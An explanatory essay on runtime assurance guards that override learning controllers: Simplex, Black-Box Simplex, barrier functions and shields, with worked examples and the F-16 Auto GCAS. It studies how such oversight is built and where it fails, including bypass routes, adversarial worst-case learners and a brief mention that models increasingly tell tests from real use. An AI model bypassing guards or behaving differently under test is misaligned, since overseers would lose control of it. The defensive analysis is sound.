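# Can a separate guard guarantee no harm from a learning system its designers cannot predict?

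## Why designers cannot predict a learning system, and the argument for guarding it

A safety guard is a separate component that checks what a machine is about to do and blocks, changes or replaces any action it does not accept. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms among the machines that have one. A filter placed around a chatbot to catch harmful text does much the same job. Part of the demand for guards comes from machine learning. A system that has learned its behaviour from data, here called a *learner*, can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, but its designers cannot say in advance what it will decide in each situation.

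Engineers who rely on a guard mostly accept that they cannot predict what a learning system will do. They claim they don't need to, because the guard will catch any harmful action it tries. Whether this claim holds depends on what exactly the designers cannot predict, because there are several kinds of ignorance and a guard does not make up for all of them.

### Behaviour from examples instead of instructions

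Ordinary safety-critical software starts from a written statement of what it must do. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives its form: if condition ψ holds when the program starts, the program will stop in a state where condition φ holds. Programmers turn φ into code. Testers compare the results with φ, and for the most critical aircraft software they must also show that their tests have produced every possible outcome of every decision in the code. The process is laborious, but it lets people trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves.

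Designers build a learning system differently. They set up a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units linked by connections, each with a numerical strength, or *weight*. They feed in an example, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for each example, and the largest models go through billions or trillions of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. In *reinforcement learning*, there may be no desired output to copy. The system tries an action and receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

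Nobody writes down a rule for the behaviour in either case. As Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm", and the rule, if it can be called one, is spread across the weights.

### Why this defeats prediction

The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says that how and why general-purpose models behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Prediction is difficult for several separate reasons.

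A learning system has no specification to check it against. Someone who builds a bird classifier may have many gigabytes of example pictures, but Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Without one, a tester who feeds in a new picture has no independent statement of the right answer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) it affects most of the inputs a learned component can receive. People who certify the security of IT products face the same problem. They test each claim on a list, such as versions and key sizes, but *SoK* (2026) describes the behaviour of a learned component as "a learned function, not a list".

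A learning system also has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A black-and-white picture of only 20 by 20 dots can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, roughly 10¹²⁰, and a camera frame is much bigger. So testers try a tiny sample and assume that the system treats similar inputs alike. That assumption is fair for a bridge, since one that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that software lacks this continuity and that its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. Image classifiers are an extreme case, since a change too small for a person to notice can flip the label. The usual measures of thorough testing don't carry over to neural networks either. Testers can easily pick inputs that activate every unit in a network, but Goodloe considers this not very meaningful.

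Conditions also change after testing. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of guards, describes how the training data may lack rare cases that the system later meets, or familiar objects may look different where the system is used. The network's predictions for a strange input sometimes scatter widely, which makes the input detectable, but sometimes they do not scatter at all, and then nothing flags the problem.

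Some learning systems also keep changing after they are deployed. A reinforcement learner can continue adjusting its weights in service, and it picks actions at random while it explores. Developers of large models keep updating them after release. Each change to the weights creates a new version that the old tests do not cover. Even with fixed weights, some algorithms involve chance, so a tester who runs the same test twice may get different results. Koopman and Wagner raise this difficulty for self-driving cars in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*.

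Designers can partly predict a learning system. They hold back some of their examples, measure the error rate on those, and get a sound statistical forecast for inputs of the same kind. Some jobs also have a specification because engineers had already solved them by conventional means. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. But designers cannot predict the individual decision in an unusual situation, and a safety claim has to cover those decisions.

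### Unknown moves inside known limits

Designers' inability to predict a learning system does no damage when the system plays chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program given the rules of chess and no other knowledge of how to play. It played 44 million games against itself, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and adjusted its weights as it went. After nine hours of training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and lost none.

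AlphaZero's designers could not have listed its moves beforehand, because anyone who could do that would play as well as the program. Yet anyone can be certain that AlphaZero will never move a rook diagonally. Its network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. The chosen move is therefore legal, whatever the network has learned and however badly its training went.

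"Unpredictable" can mean that nobody knows which action a system will take next, or that nobody knows the limits of what can happen. AlphaZero's designers could not predict its next move, but they knew its limits exactly. The whole case for guards rests on the hope that engineers can ensure the limits are known just as well when a learning system controls a car or a power plant.

The arrangement is easy to build for chess, though, because the rules are short and complete and the program knows the position exactly. The game ends when the player to move has no legal move, so the program always has a permitted move while play continues. The network can move a piece only through the step that removes illegal moves, and that step is simple enough for a programmer to check. But the step guarantees only that each move is legal, and a legal move can still give away the queen.

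### A billion hours of testing

Testing a learning system can show that it is safe enough to use without a guard if the safety requirement is modest, but not if the requirement is as strict as those for aircraft. The permitted failure rate is then so low that confirming it would take an impractical amount of testing.

Civil aviation has to deal with any catastrophic failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

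Now suppose a system fails at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and has run for t₀ hours without failing. Suppose also that the observer had no opinion about λ beforehand and held every value equally plausible. After the test, the probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

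When t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for any length of time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. Butler and Finelli convert this to 114,155 years in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need more than eleven years to accumulate those hours. After a test of 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving the next billion is about one in a million.

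One objection is that an observer with good reason to believe in the system from the start needs less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini found that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that prior belief. To claim a median of a million hours to failure after a thousand-hour test, the observer must more or less have believed in the million hours already. A better objection is that testing can be done in simulation. When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they granted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and they denied ever having set one numerical limit for all systems. They thought the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the judge of right answers deserve trust.

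The work above concerns ordinary software. A learning system is harder to test because there is no reliable way to judge whether its answers are right. Retraining also makes it a different system, so its earlier failure-free hours are weak evidence of how it will behave. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, but the *International AI Safety Report* records that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. For automated driving, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the existing test methods as fragmented, with no unified approach to validation. Testing is still a good way to find faults, but it cannot support a claim of one catastrophe in a billion hours.

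### What a guard promises

Even if nobody can verify the learner, engineers may be able to verify a smaller component between it and the world. Könighofer and colleagues argue that because a learner's behaviour is not known in advance, engineers should watch its choices as it makes them and correct the bad ones. In the paper accompanying their slides, Koopman and Wagner (2016) similarly proposed separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions, to which existing software safety methods would still apply.

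The *guard* is the component that checks what the learner proposes, also called a shield, a safety filter or run time assurance. When it rejects a proposal, it often hands over to a *fallback*, a simpler and separately checked behaviour such as braking to a halt. Other designs alter the proposed action slightly. Either way, the guard needs a *harm rule*, a written condition that stands in for "no harm". Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. The guard can subtract 30 from the distance in metres and check that the result is not negative.

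The rule is only a stand-in for preventing harm, so the guard's errors should be measured against real harm. A *miss* is a harmful action that the guard lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless one that it stops. If both aircraft fly into a hillside 40 metres apart, the guard has enforced its rule perfectly but has still missed. If it breaks up a pass at 28 metres that would have gone well, it has raised a false alarm. A designer can always eliminate misses by having the guard stop everything, but then the machine does nothing.

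A *guarantee* is a claim about how reliably the rule will be kept under listed assumptions, such as how fast the aircraft can turn and how accurate its sensors are. It can be absolute, meaning that no action will ever break the rule while the assumptions hold, or probabilistic, meaning that the chance of a violation has an upper limit. Könighofer and colleagues survey guards that offer each kind. Some permit only actions that, according to a model of the surroundings, can never lead to a violation. Others, made for settings where chance makes certainty impossible, calculate each action's probability of staying within the rule and block the action if that probability is too low.

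A probability of failure is only meaningful over a stated period. If a controller decides ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the rule per decision means it would break the rule on average once in about 28,000 hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that to keep the risk at one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, such a controller may fail on no more than about 2.8 in 10¹⁵ of its inputs. An "absolute" guarantee holds without exception within its assumptions, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is invalid when the real machine departs significantly from the model.

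### The argument in five premises

Hobbs and colleagues write that, under those assumptions, a properly verified guard keeps the whole system within the rule whatever controller it watches, and a proof supports this claim. Verifying the guard gets no harder as the learner grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they retrain the learner. But Hobbs and colleagues intend the guard to add to confidence in the system, not to replace the need for some confidence in the learner.

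The strong version drops that caution and makes prediction unnecessary. Its premises ask of the open world what chess supplied for free.

1. Harm can be stated as a rule the guard can check. A boundary that an aircraft must not cross qualifies. "The classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat" does not, in Goodloe's example, because no one can write the condition to check.
2. The guard sees danger in time. It has to detect the approach of harm early enough to act, with the sensors and computing time it really has.
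3. A safe action is always left. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, and no guard can help it.
4. The learner cannot get round the guard. Every route by which it can affect the world passes through the check; any other route is a *bypass*.
5. The guard itself works. Its code, its hardware and its fallback do what their designers verified, on every occasion that calls for them.

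Therefore no harm follows, whatever the learner decides.

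## How a guard overrules the system it watches

A guard works in a cycle that repeats many times a second. Suppose a learner is driving a car towards a wall, the harm rule is that the car must not hit it, and the guard runs every 0.1 seconds. Each cycle goes as follows.

1. Sensors measure the *state* of the car, which is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion. Two are enough here: the distance to the wall, d, and the speed, v.
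2. The learner proposes an action, such as holding its speed or accelerating at 3 m/s².
3. The guard uses a model of the car to calculate the state that the proposal would lead to 0.1 seconds later.
4. The guard tests this predicted state. If the state passes, the proposal goes to the engine and brakes unaltered. If it fails, the guard sends a different action.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the guard as a function that takes the current state and the desired action and returns the actual action, which should stay as close to the desired one as the harm rule permits. The function doesn't use the learner's inner workings, so the same guard can serve a human driver.

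The difficult part is choosing the test in step 4.

### Allowed states that are already doomed

A guard could check whether the predicted state breaks the harm rule. The *allowed set* contains every state that satisfies the rule at this moment, which here means every state where the car has not hit the wall. The guard would pass any proposal that keeps the car in this set for the next 0.1 seconds.

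That guard would let the car crash. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that take 6 m/s off its speed every second, it needs

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres.

If the car is 20 metres from the wall at that speed, it is undamaged and its state is allowed. But even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall about 1.2 seconds later at 12.6 m/s.

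The *safe set* leaves such states out. It contains only the allowed states from which some available control keeps the rule satisfied from then on. If the car can brake but not steer, these are the states where

d ≥ v² / 12.

At 10 m/s the car must be at least 8.3 metres from the wall, and at 30 m/s at least 75 metres. A car that can also steer has a larger safe set, because it may be able to go round the wall, but that set is harder to calculate.

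Looking further ahead does not fix the obvious test. Suppose the guard checks whether the car could hold its speed for one second without hitting the wall. At 25 metres and 20 m/s it could, with five metres to spare, but it is already too close to avoid the wall. A four-second look-ahead would be long enough for this car at this speed, but no single length works for every machine. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three states. The learner's action takes the machine from its starting state to a middle state, which is allowed, but from there both the learner and the fallback lead to harm. A guard that looks one step ahead allows the move to the middle state, and a longer look-ahead can be defeated by adding more allowed states between the middle state and the harm. Miller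 and colleagues call look-ahead guards popular, and in their simulations of vehicles following a leader they readily found scenarios in which vehicles with such guards broke the rule.

So the guard must test whether the predicted state is in the safe set. If the learner proposes to hold 20 m/s, the car will travel two metres before the next check and must then have 33.3 metres left to stop. The guard can therefore pass the proposal only if the wall is at least 35.3 metres away. Suppose the checks fall at 38, 36 and 34 metres. The guard passes the proposal twice, then rejects it at 34 metres and brakes, and the car stops 0.7 metres from the wall. If the guard instead waited until the car was within 33.3 metres of the wall, it would not brake until the check at 32 metres, and the car would hit the wall at 4 m/s.

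The threshold also depends on the action the learner proposes. If it proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², the car would be closer and moving faster at the next check, so the guard has to refuse at any distance under 36.4 metres. A real guard needs a further margin for sensor errors and slow brakes.

### Simplex: switching to a verified controller

One line of algebra describes the safe set for a car and a wall, but nobody can write down the safe set exactly for most machines. Engineers have therefore developed several ways to build the guard without an exact description.

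The Simplex architecture (Seto et al., 1998; Sha, 2001) pairs an unverified controller, here the learner, with a verified fallback. The guard allows the learner's action as long as the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards.

Hobbs and colleagues give two algorithms for this. In the region-based algorithm, engineers calculate in advance a set S of states from which the fallback keeps the rule. If F(x, u) is the state that the model predicts when the machine takes action u in state x, the guard's whole logic is

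- carry out the learner's action u if F(x, u) is in S;
- otherwise carry out the fallback's action.

The engineers must prove that every state in S is allowed, and that the fallback, started anywhere in S, keeps the machine in S. For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the spare distance h = d − v²/12 is the gap that would be left if the car braked to a halt now. Under full braking, each metre travelled shortens both the gap and the stopping distance by a metre, so h stays the same. A car that has enough room to stop when it starts braking will therefore have enough room until it stops.

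Miller and colleagues prove that, given such a set, the guard keeps the machine safe. The machine starts in S. At each step the guard either allows an action that keeps the machine in S or applies the fallback, which also keeps it in S. The proof holds however the learner picks its actions.

Finding the safe set S is the hard part for a machine with many state variables. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods for calculating safe sets scale badly and often produce a set much smaller than the true one. A guard that relies on such a set intervenes far earlier than it needs to.

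Their simulation-based algorithm avoids calculating the whole of S. In each cycle, the guard simulates the fallback from the predicted state. It passes the learner's action if the simulated machine obeys the harm rule throughout and finishes in a small set of states where it can remain safely for as long as necessary. For the car, these are the states in which it has stopped in front of the wall. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its designers might choose a circle that it can keep flying, and a spacecraft's designers might choose an orbit. The engineers only have to prove that the machine can stay in this final set, which is usually much easier than calculating S. However, the guard's computer must run a simulation in every cycle, and a longer simulation is more sensitive to measurement errors. A simulation also checks the rule only at separate instants, so it could miss a brief violation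 between them.

Both algorithms evaluate the learner's actions by what the *fallback* could do next, which can cause false alarms. Miller and colleagues show this with another three-state machine. The learner's action leads to a middle state from which the fallback would cause harm, but the learner's next action would return the machine to the start. Without the guard, the learner would move between these two states forever and harm nobody, but the guard blocks its first move. Improving the fallback may therefore reduce interruptions more than improving the learner.

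The designer also has to decide when the learner gets control back. Suppose the guard in the car returns control at the first opportunity, and the learner still proposes to hold its speed. Once braking has slowed the car to about 6 m/s, the spare 0.7 metres is enough for another tenth of a second at that speed, so the guard releases the brakes for one cycle, then brakes hard again. This switching, which engineers call chatter, wears out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A *latched* guard avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car stopping or a person approving the return.

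### Black-Box Simplex: keeping a plan in reserve

Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback that somebody has proved safe. If a machine's motion follows linear equations and its limits are also linear, engineers can compute the fallback and the switching rule by solving a standard kind of matrix problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out that there is no direct method for other machines in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or physical machines under computer control). The researchers propose checking each rescue plan while the machine is running, so that nobody has to verify the program that produces the plans.

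Their guard always has one such plan in memory. A cycle runs like this:

1. The learner proposes a single action.
2. A planner produces a sequence of actions that begins with the learner's action and continues with a rescue. The planner can be a neural network, and it can be wrong.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If chance or outside disturbances affect the machine, it calculates all the states that the machine could reach. If the sequence keeps the harm rule satisfied throughout and for ever afterwards, it replaces the plan in memory. Otherwise the old plan stays.
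4. The machine carries out the first action of the plan in memory and crosses it off. If only one action is left, the machine keeps repeating it.

The car's planner might always produce the plan "hold the speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a halt". At 20 m/s this plan takes 35.3 metres. At 36 metres from the wall the checker accepts it, and the car holds its speed for 0.1 seconds. At 34 metres the checker rejects the planner's new plan, so the car takes the next action in the old one, which is to brake.

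Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine never breaks the rule, whatever the learner and the planner do, if the plan in memory at the start is permanently safe and the checker never accepts a plan that isn't. This is because every action the machine takes comes from the plan in memory, and the guard only replaces that plan with another permanently safe one. Even a planner that crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop does no harm if it runs in isolation from the guard. A check that takes too long does no harm either, because the guard sets a time limit and continues with the old plan if no new one has passed by then.

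Engineers still have to verify the checker and its model of the machine. Miller and colleagues classify Black-Box Simplex as safe only where the fallback can recover from every state that satisfies the rule. The proof by Mehmood and colleagues does not need that condition, because their checker must reject any plan that ends in a state from which harm is unavoidable. A programmer who checked only that the plan caused no harm in the next few seconds, and not that the machine could stay safe permanently, would lose the guarantee.

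A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem, but a parked car could then never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learner keeps control at every step if each of its actions leaves some permanently safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan when one exists, and the checker accepts every such plan. Real planners and checkers won't be that good, so these conditions are best read as a list of the sources of false alarms.

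Researchers tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters steered by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. In one test, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle at once. With only the networks in control, two collided. With the guard, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had designed.

### Barrier functions: making the smallest change

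A Simplex guard either accepts the learner's action unchanged or replaces it entirely. If the learner brakes a little too gently, the guard discards that action and brakes as hard as it can. Another kind of guard changes the action only as much as needed to satisfy a safety condition.

The designer starts with a function h of the state that is zero on the edge of a safe region, positive inside it and negative outside. The spare distance h = d − v²/12 is such a function for the car. To keep the car in the region, it would be enough to require that h never falls while h is exactly zero. But the edge has no thickness, and a controller that did nothing until the car was exactly on it would be hard to build. So engineers use a condition that applies everywhere in the region and tightens towards the edge:

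rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is a continuous function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition lets h fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks along with h and reaches zero at the edge. If every state has an action that satisfies the condition, h is a *control barrier function*.

For many machines the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the machine moves by itself and g describes how it responds to the action u. Writing ∇h for the gradient of h, which lists how fast h changes with each state variable, the condition becomes

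∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

When the guard runs, it has measured x, so the only unknown is u, and u appears without squares or products. The guard then looks for the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_learner‖² subject to the condition above and to the machine's physical limits.

This is a *quadratic program* because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the closest permitted action is the proposal itself, so the guard changes nothing.

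In the car, u is the acceleration, and it is negative when the car brakes. The spare distance changes at the rate −v − vu/6. If the designer chooses α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the condition works out as

u ≤ −6 + 6h/v.

At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, h is 26.7 metres and the guard lets the learner accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the same speed, it allows no acceleration at 53.3 metres and requires braking of at least 1 m/s² at 50 metres, 4 m/s² at 40 metres and the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 metres. This guard would slow the car smoothly, whereas the Simplex guard would do nothing until about 35 metres and then brake at full force.

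Engineers must prove beforehand that any machine satisfying the condition on h stays inside the region, and that every state in the region offers at least one physically possible action that satisfies it. Without the second proof, the machine could reach a state where the quadratic program has no solution. The car meets the second requirement because full braking keeps h constant, and α(h) is never negative inside the region. Hobbs and colleagues also explain why the distance d alone does not work as h. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so the guard cannot use the condition to choose how hard to brake. Researchers have developed more elaborate versions of the condition for such cases. Finding a large region with a suitable h is the main difficulty, as it was with S.

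The guard's change is "smallest" only for the chosen condition. With α(h) = h, the guard starts braking at 53.3 metres if the learner's command is to hold speed, although the car could safely hold its speed for almost another second. With α(h) = 5h, the guard starts at 37.3 metres and brakes much more sharply. The guarantee holds for both as long as the model is right and the guard updates its action quickly enough, so the designer can choose between a more comfortable ride and more freedom for the learner.

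### Shields: working back from a logical rule

Barrier functions suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as distance and speed. Some rules for preventing harm concern the order of separate events, such as the rule that a lift's doors must not open until the lift has stopped. Engineers write these rules in *temporal logic*, a notation with operators for "always", "next" and "until". A *shield* is a guard that a computer builds from such a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018.

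A small example shows how the construction works. A learner controls the inlet valve of a water tank. In each step an open valve adds two litres, and people draw off either nothing or one litre, which the learner cannot predict. So the level rises by one or two litres when the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by one when it is closed. The harm rule has two parts:

- the level must always be between 1 and 9 litres;
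- to prevent wear, a valve that has just changed position must hold the new position for three steps in all.

The computer first turns the rule into a finite list of states. Each state records the water level, the valve's position and how many more steps the valve must stay put. The level alone is not enough because whether the valve may move depends on what happened earlier.

The computer then treats the situation as a game between the controller, which chooses the valve position, and the surroundings, which choose how much water people use. Starting from the states that satisfy the rule, it removes every state in which the surroundings could force a violation on the next step. For example, it removes the state with 8 litres in the tank and the valve locked open for one more step. Nothing has overflowed yet, but the level will reach 10 if nobody draws any water. The computer then repeats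 the process, removing any state from which the surroundings could force the tank into a state already removed. One of these is 6 litres with two locked steps left, since the level could rise to 8 with one step left. In the next round, it finds that opening a closed valve at 4 litres could lead to this 6-litre state, so it removes that action.

The process stops when a round removes no more states. The remaining states form the safe set for this model, and the shield is a table that lists, for each of them, the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the set. At 4 litres, the shield blocks the learner from opening a closed valve, although the tank is less than half full. At 3 litres, the learner is free to choose. At 1 litre, the shield blocks the learner from leaving a closed valve closed.

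The shield can give the learner this list before it chooses, much as AlphaZero's program removed illegal moves, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is bad. If the shield is used during training, either method also affects what the learner learns.

A shield needs no separate safety proof because of how it is built. If the program that builds it is correct and the machine starts in one of the remaining states, no sequence of choices by the learner can break the rule. This holds only if the model includes everything the surroundings might do. If the inlet pipe sometimes delivered three litres in a step, the table would still let the learner open the valve with 3 litres in the tank, and the tank could overflow.

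The size of the table is also a problem. A machine with ten variables that can each take 100 values has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states. Miller and colleagues note that solving the game requires a model of the machine and can take a lot of computation. Shields therefore suit problems that engineers can describe with a modest number of states, or simplify to that size without leaving out anything dangerous.

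### The guard in the F-16

The US Air Force has used a Simplex guard on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The guard, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Such crashes happen when pilots lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Ground collisions cause about half of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Wetsig in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

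Auto GCAS uses the simulation-based method. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares this path with a terrain profile drawn from an onboard digital map. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system takes over the instant the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. The profile includes a safety buffer, so the recovery should end with some height to spare.

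The F-16 system has only this one manoeuvre. A computer could search for a better escape in each situation, but engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity helped pilots trust the system.

Getting pilots to trust the system was a serious problem, because they fly close to the ground on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

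The designers ranked their requirements accordingly:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

The collision avoidance system puts preventing collisions last among its priorities, an order that Hobbs and colleagues consider critical to its acceptance. With this order, the designers deliberately accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also does not act when equipment it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. This is a sensible concession to a human pilot, but the same control would let a learning system bypass the guard.

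Testing of the system ended in 2010. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95 percent confident that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 emergencies. The tests fall far short of establishing a failure rate of one in a billion, but even one in 560 would be a great improvement for a pilot who would otherwise certainly die.

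On 5 May 2016 a foreign trainee was practising combat manoeuvres over Arizona when he passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, called "two recover" over the radio three times, with growing alarm. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. The trainee told Thuloweit that he woke up, saw the ground coming very fast and pulled on the controls himself, but by then the recovery was under way. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This was the system's fourth confirmed rescue.

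The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the manufacturer's Israeli branch says it has saved 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots.

All of these rescues were of human pilots, not learning systems, but the Air Force is now testing AI in the same type of aircraft. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July 2026 that tests had begun on F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026) describes April 2026 tests, on another experimental aircraft, of safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits that their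 users set.

The record of Auto GCAS is only weak evidence of how well a guard would control a learning system. Pilots are trained and strongly motivated to avoid the ground, so Auto GCAS has rarely had to step in. A learner that is still exploring, or that has found that flying low earns a higher score, might need rescuing many times a day, and in situations that no test pilot thought to try.

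## When the guarantee holds for any learner

A proof can cover every possible controller, which a track record like that of Auto GCAS cannot. Hobbs and colleagues claim that if a guard's output is always verifiably safe, the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller". The machine receives only the guard's output, so if that output is always safe, it doesn't matter what the controller sends to the guard.

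The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, relies on this. Users upload their own programs to drive small wheeled robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The staff could not realistically verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and pass its commands through a guard that uses barrier functions to change them just enough to prevent collisions. The arena suits a guard well because cameras track the robots in real time and the model of their motion is simple enough for engineers to calculate the safe set completely in advance.

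Even so, Hobbs and colleagues want some confidence in the controller itself. A guard also adds components that can fail, evidence to prepare for certification and openings for an attacker. They advise against a guard where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

The guarantee covers every controller, but only while its assumptions hold. When they fail, any remaining safety depends on the learner. Suppose the assumptions fail on one mission in 1,000, and a good learner then does something harmful one time in 100. If the two are unrelated, harm occurs on one mission in 100,000. A learner that does harm whenever it can would cause it on one mission in 1,000, which is the lowest rate that a proof covering all learners can guarantee.

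### A list with no unsafe member

The short argument leaves out that real guards work from noisy measurements and that some of them use statistical tests, so "always safe" becomes "safe with some probability". The learner might be able to influence that probability. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft preprint, September 2026) shows when the learner can't influence it. The "generator" in the title is anything that proposes actions, including a language model that writes plans.

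In this setting, an action is safe if it does not break the harm rule and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. Before each decision, the guard draws up a list of approved actions. If the learner's choice is on the list, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The list can be empty, or it can be a formula that covers infinitely many actions. For the car in the earlier example, 36 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the list could be every acceleration up to 1.9 m/s², because any of these, held for the next tenth of a second, leaves enough room to stop.

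Wan and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the following two chances are equal:

- the chance that the machine carries out an unsafe proposal when the worst possible learner is making the proposals;
- the chance that the guard's list contains an unsafe action.

The proof goes in both directions. If the machine carries out an unsafe proposal, that proposal was on the list, so the list had an unsafe member. Conversely, if the list has an unsafe member, a learner that knows everything can find and choose it.

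The proof lets the learner use the true state of the machine, every sensor error so far and the list, and coordinate its choices over the whole mission. Real learners have access to much less information. A bound that holds for the learner in the proof also holds for one that retries after a rejection, meets unfamiliar conditions or is replaced by a newer version during the mission.

Because the guarantee must hold for any learner, designers cannot rely on how the guard treats typical proposals. If the list of allowed actions contains one unsafe action among a million harmless ones, the list fails, even if no ordinary learner would ever pick that action.

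### The bound on a whole mission

For a mission of many steps, Wan and colleagues prove that

chance of breaking the harm rule ≤ Γ + Σε + η.

Each term is the chance of one kind of failure.

- **Γ** is the chance that, at any time in the mission, the true state lies outside the range that the guard has estimated for it. Suppose the car's sensor reads 36 metres and the guard allows for an error of half a metre. It may then approve only actions that are safe at every distance from 35.5 to 36.5 metres, which lowers the limit from 1.9 to 0.4 m/s². Γ is the chance that the error ever exceeds half a metre.
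- **ε** is the chance, at one step, that the guard's calculation approves an action that is not safe throughout the estimated range. The sign Σ means that the ε of every step is added up.
- **η** is the risk left over from the work that engineers did before the machine went into service. They have to certify that safe actions and properly timed handovers to the fallback will keep the rule satisfied. For the car, η would include the chance that the brakes deliver less than the 6 m/s² in the calculation.

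If none of these failures happens on a mission, then at every step the true state is inside the estimated range, and every action on the list is safe throughout that range. If the learner picks a listed action, the action is safe. If it picks anything else, the fallback takes over. Only safe actions came before, so this is a handover the engineers certified. The machine can therefore break the rule only on a mission with at least one of the failures. The chance of that is never more than the sum of the failures' separate chances, even if the failures are related.

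The bound does not depend on the learner because the proof uses only whether the learner's choice was on the list, not how the learner made it.

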